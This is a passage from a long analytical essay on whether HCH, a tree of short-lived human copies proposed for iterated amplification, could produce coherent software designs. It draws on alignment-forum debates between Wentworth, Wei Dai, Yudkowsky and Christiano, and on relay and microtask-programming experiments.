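A root that can read only ten words can't read even one of the 60-word interfaces. In principle, someone could write down the person's response to every possible message of up to ten words and replace the person with the resulting table. So if this kind of HCH can design a calendar program, enough consultations of a fixed table can do it too. That may be possible, since computers also work by very simple steps, but we would learn little about it from evidence about what people can design in 15 minutes.

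### What strong HCH adds

People often call the basic scheme "weak HCH". In strong HCH, a node can also send follow-up messages. These alone would not connect two branches of the tree, but strong HCH also lets a message contain a pointer to another copy, as Ought explains. The root can give the copy designing reminders a pointer to the copy that designed repeating events. The reminders copy can then ask the other copy what a weekly meeting is, and the root doesn't have to read the answer.

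This should greatly reduce the traffic through the root, but it spreads information better than decisions. In Ought's account, sending a message to a copy creates a new version of that copy, which has seen the message. The sender receives a pointer to the new version, while everyone else's pointers still lead to the old one.

Suppose the reminders copy persuades the repeating-events copy to store each weekly meeting separately. The invitations copy then consults the repeating-events copy as it was before that conversation, and it replies that a series is a single entry. Both conversations were clear, but the resulting designs are incompatible. To make the agreement binding, someone has to report it to a node above all three copies.

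Ought has a good reason for this restriction. Each copy has the simple job of returning whatever would most help the copy that called it. That job becomes much less clear if a change in one branch can affect work far away without going through a parent. Some looser versions of strong HCH give the copies a shared memory they can all read and write. This would resemble the OS/360 workbook and let agreements spread, but it would also let copies overwrite one another's decisions.

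Copies that can question one another may also need each other's answers before they can give their own. The reminders copy wants to know how the calendar stores a series before it decides anything, while the repeating-events copy first wants to know what reminders require. When the commenter cousin_it raised the general problem under Christiano's post, Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique answer if questions can lead back to themselves. He added that if one of the possible answers is bad, somebody has to rule it out. In the calendar program, both copies could settle on a single entry or both on separate ones. Either result would be consistent, but the definition of HCH doesn't determine which one they reach.

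### Summaries and pointers

If no node can hold the whole design, the root needs a substitute. A summary takes the least work, but the root has to specify what it should contain, and the copy that writes it has to guess what the other parts of the design will need.

It would help if the root asked every copy to list its assumptions, but a copy that has always pictured a weekly meeting as one entry may not recognise this as an assumption. Copies also tend to leave out discoveries that nobody asked about. Suppose the copy working on the phone version realises that a phone may be offline for a week, so two people could change the same meeting without knowing about each other's changes. This affects nearly every part of the calendar, but if the root asked only how to display the calendar on a small screen, the copy may never mention the problem.

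Pointers avoid the loss of detail because the full text stays available through them. Ought introduces them with the problem of sorting a list of a million items, which is too long for any copy to read. Pointers would let the root get the list sorted without reading it. A node could hand each half of its list to another copy and have a third merge the sorted halves by repeatedly comparing the first remaining item in each.

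It could do so because it knew a method in advance and the method compares only two items at a time. Ought points out that a tree whose nodes have helpers and pointers is computationally universal, meaning it can carry out any procedure a computer can. If a step-by-step procedure for designing coherent systems exists, a tree could follow it, but this doesn't help a root that doesn't know the procedure.

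Without one, the root has little basis for deciding which pointers to open. The conflict between reminders and repeating events stays hidden until some copy opens both designs with the right question in mind. If neither design looks suspicious from outside, no copy has a particular reason to do so.

### A written design document

Brooks's architects controlled the design of the System/360 hardware through a manual, and the root could try something similar. It would write down the main concepts and conventions, or ask other copies to draft them, and give every copy a pointer to the result.

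A 3,000-word document would use up a copy's whole reading allowance before the copy started work, while a 500-word one would use a sixth of it. Copies could manage the longer document by leaving it unopened and asking helpers whether it covers a particular point, such as whether a command takes the date before the title.

The more serious weakness, which Naur's compiler example illustrated, is that a copy may not realise it should ask. Here HCH has an advantage over any human organisation, because its copies are free. Suppose the document contains 50 conventions and 1,000 copies have each designed a small piece. The root can order 50,000 checks, one for each piece against each convention. No company would pay for that many checks, but they make the design depend much less on somebody noticing the relevant convention at the right moment.

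Group B might well have avoided its worst patches if someone had asked it whether each facility in the documentation already did what the patch was for. Answering would probably still take an understanding of the program, as Naur would reply, but recognising a resemblance that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it.

Ought also describes a way to keep some decisions consistent without a document. The system could save every answer and reuse it whenever a copy receives the same question. Two branches that ask whether the date comes before the title would then get the same reply. This works only if both think to ask and use nearly the same words. If a copy adds details about its own part to get a better answer, it is asking a different question and may not get the saved reply.

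Even with a document, the root, or whichever copies draft it, still has to do the hardest work. They have to choose the concepts near the start, before anyone has worked out the details that would show whether the concepts are any good.

### Looking for contradictions

The root could ask other copies to find conflicts instead of preventing them. Ought considers a command it calls reflection, which turns the entire tree of questions and answers into an object other copies can inspect. The root would then only need to request a search for inconsistencies and decide what to do about the results. A copy further down might also use the command to look up the tree. For example, the copy designing reminders could find out, without asking, that its question was part of a design for a shared calendar.

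Comparing 1,000 pieces two at a time takes 499,500 comparisons, which is no obstacle in HCH. But some conflicts appear only when a copy considers three pieces together. Suppose the phone version updates once a day, reminders appear only on the phone, and users can create a meeting an hour before it starts. Any two of these can work together, but with all three, the reminder may arrive after the meeting. Checking every group of three takes about 166 million comparisons, and larger groups take many more.

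The results could also be too long for the root to read. If one comparison in a thousand finds a conflict between two pieces, there will be about 500 conflicts. Describing each in 60 words would take 30,000 words, ten times what the root can read. Perhaps 400 of them come from a single disagreement about what a weekly meeting is. A subtree that could recognize this and report it in one sentence would be very useful, but it would be doing a large part of the architect's job.

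For a similar reason, Ought doubts that reflection will be easy. The nodes inspecting the tree see only small portions of it, like the nodes that made the mistakes. If combining many small pieces of thinking can't solve the original problem, it may not be enough to diagnose what went wrong either.

A design can be incoherent without contradicting itself. Perez De Rosso and Jackson objected to Git's staging area partly because most users do not need it, and a search for contradictions would miss that kind of flaw. The root could ask other copies to look for needless complications, but those are harder to define than contradictions, and a copy that sees one function at a time can usually think of some use for it.

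### Rounds of revision

In weak HCH a copy's answer is final, so a poor first split by the root spoils everything below it. Ought describes an alternative in which every question keeps its own workspace after the first answer. Fresh copies visit the workspaces in turn, and each makes a small improvement or leaves the workspace unchanged. If a copy changes an answer, the system marks the workspace above as stale so that another copy will revisit it. If a copy rewords a question, the workspace that answers it becomes stale too.

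The root is then a workspace that any number of copies can visit, rather than a single copy with 15 minutes, and they can change the first split after seeing its results. Of these methods, this probably comes closest to how an architect learns from builders' complaints. Each copy has to understand the state of the design from what the workspace shows. Something also has to choose which workspace the next copy visits, since no copy sees more than one. Ought suggests that cycling through them all may be good enough in theory, although the choice could greatly affect the amount of work.

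Revision may never settle. If one copy revises reminders while another revises repeating events, each may adopt the other's idea of a weekly meeting, and the two parts will disagree as much as before. Changing one workspace at a time avoids this.

Small improvements can also preserve a bad concept. Suppose the calendar stores a series as one entry with a list of exceptions. The first exception is for cancelled meetings, and later visitors add others for moved meetings, room changes, and guests who want different reminders. Each addition improves the design. Storing each meeting separately would be better, but switching would at first make dozens of workspaces wrong, so no single visit would seem to improve anything. Brooks wanted the architect to scrap a design when too many good ideas did not fit it. For a copy to recommend that, it would need to see that the exceptions were piling up and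 have permission to make the design temporarily worse.

### An architect made of many copies

Perhaps the architect could be a whole subtree rather than a single node. The root would give that subtree authority by telling every other copy to put design questions to it and follow its decisions. The subtree would supply the knowledge needed to make those decisions.

The subtree's top node has the same limits as the root, so if that node has to hold the design, the problem has only moved down a level. The subtree could instead use an arrangement Ought calls iteration, in which copies work on the same problem one after another and each leaves notes for the next.

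This largely solves the shortage of time. Ten architects working for ten months on OS/360's specifications would have put in about 16,000 hours, or 64,000 shifts of 15 minutes. HCH can easily supply a copy for each shift. Each copy in the chain would start with no memory of the earlier shifts and depend entirely on notes.

Each copy in a chain still has little time to read. At 250 words a minute, reading 3,000 words of notes takes 12 of a copy's 15 minutes and leaves three for design. Reading only 1,500 words leaves nine minutes, but then the main ideas of the system have to fit in those 1,500 words. The chain can keep everything else behind pointers and look it up when needed. So a chain of copies could probably act as architect for a system in which a few rules settle most of the interfaces, provided each new copy can learn to apply the rules in a few minutes.

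Other systems would need a more radical arrangement, in which the subtree as a whole understands the design but no single copy does. Ought reviews one such proposal, called meta-execution, in which a tree of copies chooses each action of a node. The node's question and notes are behind pointers, and each copy opens only the pieces it needs. The combined node can handle far more text than any person could read in the time, though a person still makes every small choice at the bottom of the tree.

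Nobody knows how much an HCH tree could achieve. A commenter on Christiano's post asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could put ten questions to the level below. Christiano guessed that, if pointers were allowed, they might go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, but he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree would involve about 1.1 billion days of thinking, or three million years. The commenter replied that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what a typical day in the tree would look like. Christiano did not answer in the thread.

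If no copy has time to learn the theory, some copy must still write each sentence about it correctly, using definitions and results that other copies have supplied. In a mathematical subject, a copy can often check that a step follows without understanding what the step is for. Design decisions depend more on purpose. To decide whether guests should hear about every change to a meeting, for example, a copy needs to know what sharing a calendar is supposed to achieve. A short explanation might be enough for one such decision, but the architect subtree would have to supply the right explanation for thousands of them.

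According to *Towards formalizing universality*, whether iterated amplification keeps working as systems become more capable seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. The post leaves open whether some kinds of reasoning work even though people fundamentally can't understand them.

Because HCH is computationally universal, its copies could in principle produce a coherent design by simulating a brilliant architect's brain in tiny steps, without any of them understanding the design. This is unsatisfying because the people proposing HCH wanted answers that a person would reach by steps they understood and endorsed, and copies that manipulate symbols for a simulated mind give no such assurance. The design would also still come from one mind that knew the whole system.

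### Checking a design and finding one

Many of these methods work much better for checking a coherent design than for finding one. Suppose somebody hands the root a calendar program with 200 commands and claims that every command takes the date before the title. The root can have 200 copies check one command each. If they all reply "yes", the nodes above can condense the 200 replies into one "yes" and lose nothing. If one command breaks the rule, the root needs to hear about only that one to reject the claim.

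This is why a root that could not read a design might still judge it fairly well. It would need a list of the rules the design follows, a claim that they settle nearly all the interfaces, and copies to test every part of the claim. It would still have to judge whether the rules were good, because a calendar could follow a bad concept with complete consistency.

With unlimited copies, a root could in theory search every possible design that a 500-word list of rules can describe. Copies would generate every such list, build a design from each, and compare the designs two at a time until one was left. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ lists, so no system that people could train would come close to imitating this search. The method is also unreliable, because even if a comparison wrongly favoured a bad design only once in a million times, so many candidates would include an enormous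 number that were bad in ways the checkers overlooked.

A more realistic root might ask for 1,000 proposals and run 999 comparisons. The requests would have to differ, because copies of one person who receive identical questions are likely to propose much the same thing. This method could find a good set of rules if a fair number of copies can think of one in a few minutes. It won't help if only someone who has already worked through many details can think of good rules.

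How much that matters depends on whether understanding builds on itself. Suppose an architect works through 1,000 small questions, and each adds 1% of what the architect understood at the start. The root has time for only ten questions, but its subtrees answer them fully, so each adds 50%. If the gains simply add up, the architect ends with 11 times the original understanding and the root with 6 times, less than a twofold difference. But a designer who understands more asks better questions, so each answer may instead add its percentage to everything understood so far. Then the root ends with about 58 times the original understanding and the architect with about 21,000 times.

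These percentages are invented, and real progress on a design is much less steady. The root could also ask a subtree what to ask next, but to get a useful reply it would have to explain what it had learned so far, which would use up its time and leave out whatever it couldn't put into words. A chain of copies has time for far more than ten questions, so it could in principle catch up with the architect, but only to the extent that the notes preserve each copy's understanding. Naur thought the most important part would be lost.

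## Whether lessons from human teams carry over to HCH

Most of the evidence about dividing up design work comes from teams of people, who often want different things and whose time costs money. The copies in an HCH tree all want the same thing and cost nothing, but each starts work with no memory of what the others have done. Whether a tree would have the same troubles as a team depends on whether those troubles come from conflicting goals, the cost of people's time, or not knowing what others have done.

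### Wentworth's infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people are generally bad at dividing intellectual problems, and that HCH would be bad at it too because its nodes imitate people. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and thought its flaws would be obvious to anyone who had done intellectual work at a company with more than a dozen staff. He also thought the poor results of an early experiment by Ought confirmed his view. He presented this as a deliberately one-sided rant, harsher than his considered view, but defended most of it when others objected.

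One of Wentworth's examples was a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve, and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expected the contract to be much better if the owner also knew the law. Businesses have had this problem for centuries and would gain a lot from a general solution, but he didn't think they had found one.

The problem in this example arises because each person knows something the other doesn't, not because either is selfish or lazy. Copies in HCH start with the same knowledge, but they learn different things as they work. After ten minutes, the copy designing reminders for the calendar program knows things about reminders that the copy designing invitations does not, so the two are in much the same position as the lawyer and the owner.

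If people divide problems so badly, it seems odd that large companies exist. One critic pointed out that nearly all the start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator that sold or went public for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success usually leads to hiring, not the other way round, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. His more important point was that a group of 100 can always match its best member by letting that person do the whole job, so a group's success proves little by itself. For HCH, the question is whether a group can succeed when no member does a large piece of the work.

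By that test, several of the cases in earlier sections give HCH little support, because one person did a large part of the thinking even though many people contributed. Robert Thau supplied Apache's new architecture, and a single designer dominated some of the large projects that Curtis and his colleagues studied. Failures at companies are also weak evidence against HCH, because companies rarely divide work into 15-minute pieces.

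Wentworth accepted that many problems divide well, including those that production lines solve. But he thought that a method for aligning AI would face a huge number of subproblems, and that it might fail if people couldn't divide even one of them. Someone who doubts that HCH can design coherent systems needs only the narrower claim that coherent design is a problem people can't divide. Wentworth's experience at technology companies supports that claim, but he offered only anecdotes.

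A defender of HCH gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. Different copies could check the safety, price and walkability of each neighbourhood, others could combine these findings into a verdict on it, and more copies could compare the neighbourhoods in a knockout tournament. This works because a neighbourhood's safety doesn't depend on what another copy concludes about prices. The calendar program is different because a good design for reminders depends on what another copy decides about repeating events.

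### Shared values and free labour

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about alignment, objected that Wentworth was applying intuitions about human organisations to something very different. People in an organisation have different interests and values, even when most of them are trying to help, but copies of one person share theirs. HCH can also add any number of coordinators, while organisations have to economise on staff.

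He based the first point on economics. Economists explain many of the inefficiencies of firms and markets by assuming that people want different things and so have to bargain with and monitor one another. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of these inefficiencies would disappear from their models, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist. Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he wanted to know why shared values and unlimited free labour would not be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations.

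Wentworth answered the point about free labour by saying that if extra coordinators helped much, companies would spend a larger share of their budgets on them. But he admitted that managers might avoid hiring coordinators who would compete with them for influence, and that good coordinators are very expensive. Neither reason applies to HCH, so we can infer little about what a million free coordinators could achieve from the number that companies employ. However, if the person being copied is a poor coordinator, all the copies will be too.

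Wentworth described working at start-ups of about 20 people where nearly everyone wanted the company to succeed, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. This is good evidence that shared goals are not enough to prevent such problems. But the people at those start-ups also differed in knowledge, taste and habits, so the example doesn't show how much trouble would remain among copies of one person.

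Wentworth thought much of the difficulty lay in credit assignment, or working out which contributions helped to produce a result. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, since people claim credit they have not earned, but Wentworth thought information mattered at least as much. Another participant supported him with a story about housemates who spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating what each of them could do. They replaced their rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million risk of catching covid. They all trusted one another to report their risks honestly, but the charge still saved a great deal of negotiation because each person could see from it how much an outing would burden the others.

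HCH would need information like this whenever labour was limited. Ought describes a version in which each node has a budget. When a node asks a question, it limits how much the copy answering it may use, and the system deducts whatever the copy uses. The node learns how much that was, but not whether it was well used. Suppose the root allows 300 units for reminders and 300 for printing, and the copies use all of it. The root can't easily tell whether another 100 units would uncover a serious conflict between reminders and time zones or only improve the page margins.

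Wei Dai replied that detailed, labour-intensive work isn't necessarily a problem for a tree with free labour. In the idealised scheme, the root could commission both investigations. That is an advantage over any company, but it does not give the root more time to read the results.

Shared values also help HCH, because no copy will hide a delay to protect its career or defend a feature because its department built it. But the start-ups suggest that shared values remove only some of the difficulty.

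### Messages that spread well

Wentworth also argued that a tree of honest copies could mislead its root. Suppose a copy near the bottom ignores its task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, giving a persuasive argument. The copy above is convinced and passes the message on. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the root will be those that copies are most likely to pass on, whether or not they are true. Wentworth expected well-meaning copies to make this worse by leaving out evidence against their own answers, as people often do without thinking.

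A small difference in persuasiveness can have a large effect. Suppose each node passes on a dull but true warning 50% of the time and a gripping but false one 90% of the time. After six nodes, 1.6% of the true warnings and 53% of the false ones remain. Even if there were equal numbers of each at the start, the root would receive about 34 false warnings for every true one.

In the calendar program, one copy might insist that the whole design revolve around time zones and tell a vivid story about a missed flight. Another might report that two commands take the date in different places. The second message is much duller but may matter more for coherence.

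That calculation assumes each node judges the message independently. The odds are probably worse with copies of one person, because an argument that fools one copy is likely to fool the next. People in a company have different weaknesses, so a bad argument is more likely to reach someone who sees through it.

How often this would happen is unknown. Wentworth didn't expect copies of himself to fall for such messages, because they would be looking out for them. But he warned that most people imagine an organisation made of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong. He was more hopeful about copies organised as a society, with small teams working in person, public forums, and rewards for solving open problems. So his objection is mainly to the tree structure and the lack of direct contact between its branches.

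### Many short efforts and one long one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had raised a related doubt in 2018 about capability amplification, Christiano's term for making a system more capable by combining many runs of it. Yudkowsky imagined copies of a smart person who starts knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stops working when the day ends. He asked how such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without computing them all. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain the technique well enough for someone to use it in a design.

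Yudkowsky ruled out having the copies run a more intelligent program in tiny steps, because their good intentions would not influence a program none of them understood.

He objected to the one-day limit, not to the use of copies, and believed a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. Christiano needed the limit because researchers could not collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which imagines workers who each have between 15 minutes and a day, raises the same question of whether tasks can be broken into pieces that small.

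Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time to think. He thought the dispute was about how far thinking can be divided, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

Testing is a sensible way to settle the dispute, but Christiano does not explain in his reply how the copies would get from algebra to the new method. By saying "eventually", he skips over how hard this would be when each copy has only the notes of earlier ones to build on.

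Alex Zhu, who wrote a guide to Christiano's programme, tried to make the optimistic view more intuitive by arguing that difficult insights come from chains of easier ones. He roughly estimated that a person with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years of reflection. Even if one person who lived that long could do this, HCH would have to do the same work in short pieces, and treating the two as equivalent repeats the mistake Brooks found in the man-month.

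Yudkowsky also compared amplification with programs that play Go. A program can keep improving by training on the results of its own longer searches, because the rules of the game determine who won. If it has only its own evaluations of its moves, their quality limits how far it can improve. No rule determines whether a revised calendar is better than the old one, so the copies who revise it have to rely on Hugh's taste. Hugh therefore needs good taste in design as well as enough time to use it.

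### Ramp-up at every call

HCH has no deadline and no experienced staff who would lose time training newcomers. But every copy is itself a newcomer, so at each call a copy has to learn the background to its task again.

A programmer who takes a month to learn a project and stays for two years spends about 4% of that time on ramp-up, while a copy that reads background for five of its 15 minutes spends a third. The lost labour hardly matters if we can always add more copies, but it does matter whether the background fits into one call. If a decision requires 20 minutes of reading, no copy with 15 minutes can make it, even if there are a million of them.

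Another sceptic, who had worked on many engineering teams, had found that ten people could design something better than any of them could alone, but only because they constantly explained things to one another until they understood much of the same material. This sceptic thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would wreck the project. If, for illustration, everyone needed a month to understand the project, ten people working for ten months would have 90 of their 100 person-months left for design. A hundred people working for one month would also work 100 person-months, but would have none left for design.

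HCH would need less training than Brooks's teams. His newcomers had to learn the technology as well as the project, but copies of an experienced programmer already know the technology. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that researchers could also develop an elaborate procedure for dividing the work, and every copy would know it. A company would have to train each employee separately. Wentworth accepted this advantage, but said that if HCH depended on it, researchers should make it more central to their proposals and test such procedures on people now.

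This preparation can teach the person how to split a design and when to state an assumption, but not the concepts of a new calendar program, because the copies choose those after the work begins. An architect depends heavily on knowing the concepts of the design, so the lack of memory is HCH's clearest disadvantage compared with a team.

### Agreement without messages

Copies should communicate more easily than colleagues, because they use words in the same way and can guess what the reader will find confusing. Shah thought that explaining something to a copy of himself who did not already know the answer would still be hard, though much easier than explaining it to someone else.

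Copies may also agree without communicating. Suppose the copy designing reminders needs to know whether the calendar stores a weekly meeting as one entry or many. It could ask itself what it would have chosen if it had been designing the feature for repeating events, and assume the other copy chose the same. This guess should be good if the choice depends mainly on taste, which the copies share, but it could easily be wrong if the choice depends on something the other copy discovered while working.

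For the small decisions that worried Brooks, the guesses would have to be very reliable. Suppose the calendar needs 20 conventions, and the designer of each part has to guess all of them. The share of parts that follow all 20 depends heavily on how often each guess is right:

| Chance of guessing each convention correctly | Parts that follow all 20 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

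If strangers guess correctly 70% of the time and copies of one person 95%, the copies do far better, but nearly two-thirds of their parts still break at least one convention. The copies would still need a written manual or someone to check their work. How well they would actually match is unknown, and it probably varies a lot with the kind of decision.

This similarity also makes copies worse at catching one another's mistakes. If five independent reviewers each miss a flaw one time in five, all of them miss it only once in 3,125 times. But copies of one person will all miss the kinds of flaw that person never notices, no matter how many of them review the work.

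If it never occurs to Hugh that a meeting might run past midnight, every copy of him will assume that meetings start and end on the same day. The calendar could have excellent conceptual integrity and still be useless to a hospital's night staff.

One possible remedy is to build the tree from copies of a small group instead of one person, so that several people discuss the question at each node. This adds other points of view, but it brings back disagreement, and the group has to spend some of its few minutes talking. Brooks made a similar compromise when he gave his surgeon a copilot to argue with.

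### Steps that have to wait

Some work has to happen in sequence, however many people are available. *A note about differential technological development* applies this to alignment research. If the field has to rethink its approach three times before it can see the problem clearly, it will struggle to reach that point in five years, no matter how large it becomes.

In Ought's thought experiment, copies answer instantly, so a tree can take a thousand steps in a row without delay. A software team can't do this, but its members don't have to rely on notes at every step, as the copies do.

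One participant in the debate over Wentworth's argument pointed out that, in a system researchers could really train, a wider tree needs only more copies of the same model, while a deeper one needs more rounds of training. Shah was more impressed by how much each round adds. He argued that if every copy asks two questions, 100 rounds approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ copies, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that the problems of real bureaucracies seem to get worse with size, and that he would need a reason to expect the trend to reverse in enormous organisations. Neither had evidence about organisations anywhere near that large.

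Other steps have to wait for the outside world. A team can release its calendar, hear within a week that the night staff can't enter their shifts, and change how the calendar defines a meeting. A week's trial takes a week however fast the copies think, and a copy with 15 minutes can't wait for the result. A later copy could use the result only if someone outside the tree ran the trial and included the complaints in a new question.

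## Experiments in which people saw only a small piece

Nobody can run HCH, but researchers can put people under some of the same limits. They can give each person a short task and little knowledge of the rest of the job, then check whether the results fit together.

### Ten minutes each

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment that Ought ran in autumn 2018, in which programmers worked on a problem one after another for ten minutes each. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem. Each later player also received the code so far and a shared document of notes, but had seen none of the earlier work before their turn. The relay ended when someone computed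 the right answer, which the website could confirm.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The relays took 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would have been enough for a lone programmer to solve many of them. But some problems received far more time than others. One had 41 players, while 15 had five or fewer and so received at most 50 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on this kind of problem. They thought players might improve with practice.

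Counting solved problems also hides some progress. After 13 attempts at a problem called "A Scoop of Blancmange", the players' answer was wrong by only one part in a hundred million, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

Reading took up much of the time. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, this player needed the full ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. Some players began labelling notes so that others could skip the less useful ones, and some spent their turns tidying the document. A reader of the write-up suggested telling one player in every few to do only that. This might well help, although that player would still have to understand the notes within ten minutes.

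The 41 players who worked on the same problem had nearly seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code was still wrong when the last player finished. A programmer looking for a bug like this has to understand both the problem and the code, and few players had time for both.

The player who described the long documents made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained step. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that test in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. Its interface is extremely simple, since it takes a number and returns "yes" or "no". But an earlier player had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed the test.

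Explaining more to the next person may not always help. Goldhaber and Evans mention a related experiment in which people could pass on only limited information about how to use a tool. When they passed on a theory of why the tool worked, the next person could do worse, possibly because the theory discouraged experimenting. Naur thought programmers needed a theory of their program, but notes containing a wrong theory could leave the next programmer worse off than notes containing no theory.

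### What a relay can test

The players in the relay formed a chain, and none of them acted as the root of a tree by dividing up the whole job, waiting for the results and deciding what to do about them. Any player could change the approach, but someone else took over ten minutes later. The experiment therefore shows some of what goes wrong when nobody keeps the whole job in mind. It does not test a tree with an architect at the top, so the results don't support as strong a case against HCH as Wentworth makes from them.

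Among the arrangements Ought considered for HCH, the closest to the relay is the chain of copies that leave notes for one another. The players were at a disadvantage compared with copies because they had different programming habits and had to invent a way of working together as they went along. One of the organisers later said that little could be concluded about factored cognition, because they couldn't tell how far the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software was to blame.

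The players had help that designers lack, because they could check their answer on Project Euler. They could also open all the notes and code, though they often didn't have time to read them.

In 2019 Ought ran experiments with software called Mosaic, which divided a task into a tree and showed each person only one node. This setup is much closer to HCH, and Goldhaber and Evans accepted that the relay would matter less if trees turned out to be important.

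### Programs built from five-minute tasks

Thomas LaToza, a software engineering researcher at George Mason University, and his colleagues have worked on what they call microtask programming. In their experiments, a crowd builds a program through tasks that usually take about five minutes each, and nobody has to read all the code.

In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019), Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues asked nine people to build the part of a to-do list application that stores and retrieves the items. The researchers acted as the client and supplied the overall design. They specified 12 functions, such as creating an item or fetching all of a user's items, and described what each should do. They could also define the format of the data. The workers had a ready-made set of functions for storing data.

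A worker received one function at a time, with its description, current code and tests. The worker picked a behaviour the function still lacked, such as rejecting a date in the wrong format, then wrote a test for it and the code to pass the test. Another worker reviewed the result. No task could last longer than 15 minutes, the same limit as in Ought's thought experiment.

Workers submitted their first task an average of 24 minutes after starting. Over two sessions they completed 350 tasks, half of them reviews. They produced 216 lines of code and 397 lines of tests, and the finished program had 27 of the 34 behaviours the researchers checked. Four of the seven failures came from a missing condition in one function. After the researchers fixed the defects, the program worked in a real to-do application.

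The crowd was slow, however. The completed tasks took 21 hours, and the workers wrote only about ten lines of the program and about 19 lines of tests per hour. Aghayi and colleagues attributed some of this slowness to the time workers spent learning about each function and its current state, even though the tasks were small.

The workers also made few design decisions. They wrote 13 functions, 12 of which the researchers had specified. The defects were missing or faulty behaviours rather than inconsistencies between functions, but the design gave the workers few chances to make inconsistent choices.

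### Trouble at the interfaces

Earlier microtask systems gave workers more opportunities to contradict one another. In CrowdCode, built by LaToza and others, one person might write a function's tests while another wrote its code. Both worked from the same description but sometimes interpreted it differently. Aghayi and colleagues explain that workers in such systems could also write code that relied on functions or data that did not exist.

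They had much the same problem as the copies in the calendar program who had different ideas of a weekly meeting. The later system avoided some of these conflicts by making one person responsible for both the test and the code for each behaviour. This is a sensible way to divide the work, because the test and the code have to agree completely. But it can only remove disagreements within a function, not between functions.

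Suppose a worker is writing a function that fetches a user's overdue items and finds that the function does not receive today's date. The worker cannot add it as an input, because the function may already be used by parts of the program that the worker cannot see. In the 2019 system, the worker had to report the problem, and work on that function stopped until the client resolved it. Brooks's implementers were supposed to telephone an architect with similar problems. The crowd could work without seeing the whole program partly because the client could see it.

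Aghayi and colleagues hoped thousands of people might one day build a large application this way. They acknowledged that the client still did the high-level design and that nobody knew how many tasks would have to wait for others. They also expected programs such as interactive web pages to be harder, because many parts share the same changing data and a worker who sees one function may not know what else affects it.

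### Microtasks at a telephone company

Saito, Aghayi and colleagues (2020), in *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?*, tried the method on a real project at NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company. The project was to replace a web application through which about 50 people managed the closing of NTT's accounts. Six employees from other projects worked on the replacement in their spare time at work.

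Two full-time engineers handled the design. One spent a week defining the data, the system's uses, its screens and the navigation between them. The other spent a second week turning this into small specifications. During the programming, the second engineer also built the parts that required a deeper understanding of the data and left the rest to the crowd. The project took seven weeks, and the crowd wrote about 2,800 lines. *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020) gives the whole project's size as 8,000 lines, so if both figures cover the same kind of code, the crowd wrote roughly a third of it.

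Crowd workers could start contributing within about two hours, most of which they spent setting up their computers. They attended a half-hour meeting that covered the method and deliberately left out the project. Joining a software project can otherwise take weeks, so this is good evidence that small, well-specified tasks can greatly reduce the time newcomers need before they can contribute. Somebody still had to specify the tasks, though, and two engineers spent the whole project supporting six part-time workers.

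When a worker asked what a specification meant, the engineer who had written it answered. If the answer was useful to others, the engineer added it to a wiki that new workers had to read. The wiki closely resembled the log of questions and answers that Brooks's architects kept for the System/360 hardware. Even so, the engineer found several defects when joining the parts. Some went back to the crowd, and the engineer fixed the others.

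The engineers also had an easier design problem than most. The old application had been in use for five years, so they could see what the new one had to do before they divided it up. A root node designing something new would have no earlier version to work from.

### When the plan can change

Few projects start with such a complete plan. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues began their pilot studies for *Flash Organizations* (2017) with a method from *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2014), in which paid experts complete a sequence of linked tasks and hand their work on. The pilots kept failing at open-ended goals because nobody could break those goals down completely in advance.

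They replaced the fixed sequence with a hierarchy in which each project had a leader, with teams below. Anyone could copy the current plan, change its tasks, roles or teams, and send the new version to the person one level up, who decided whether to accept it. Everyone could also read and discuss the proposals in a shared chat channel.

Three leaders from outside the research group used this system for six weeks. A medical student had an application built that lets ambulance crews send reports to a hospital. A group of game designers produced a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture produced a website for planning workshops with clients. In total, they hired 93 people online, who worked for 3,261 hours and wrote 52,000 lines of code. Three outside experts judged the quality of the results acceptable.

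The plans changed 566 times, sometimes in ways no one had foreseen when the work began. In the medical project, the programmers found they could not continue without a system to store and send the data, so the leader hired a team to build one. When ambulance crews tried a prototype, their comments showed that the design did not suit the most serious injuries, so the leader sketched a new one.

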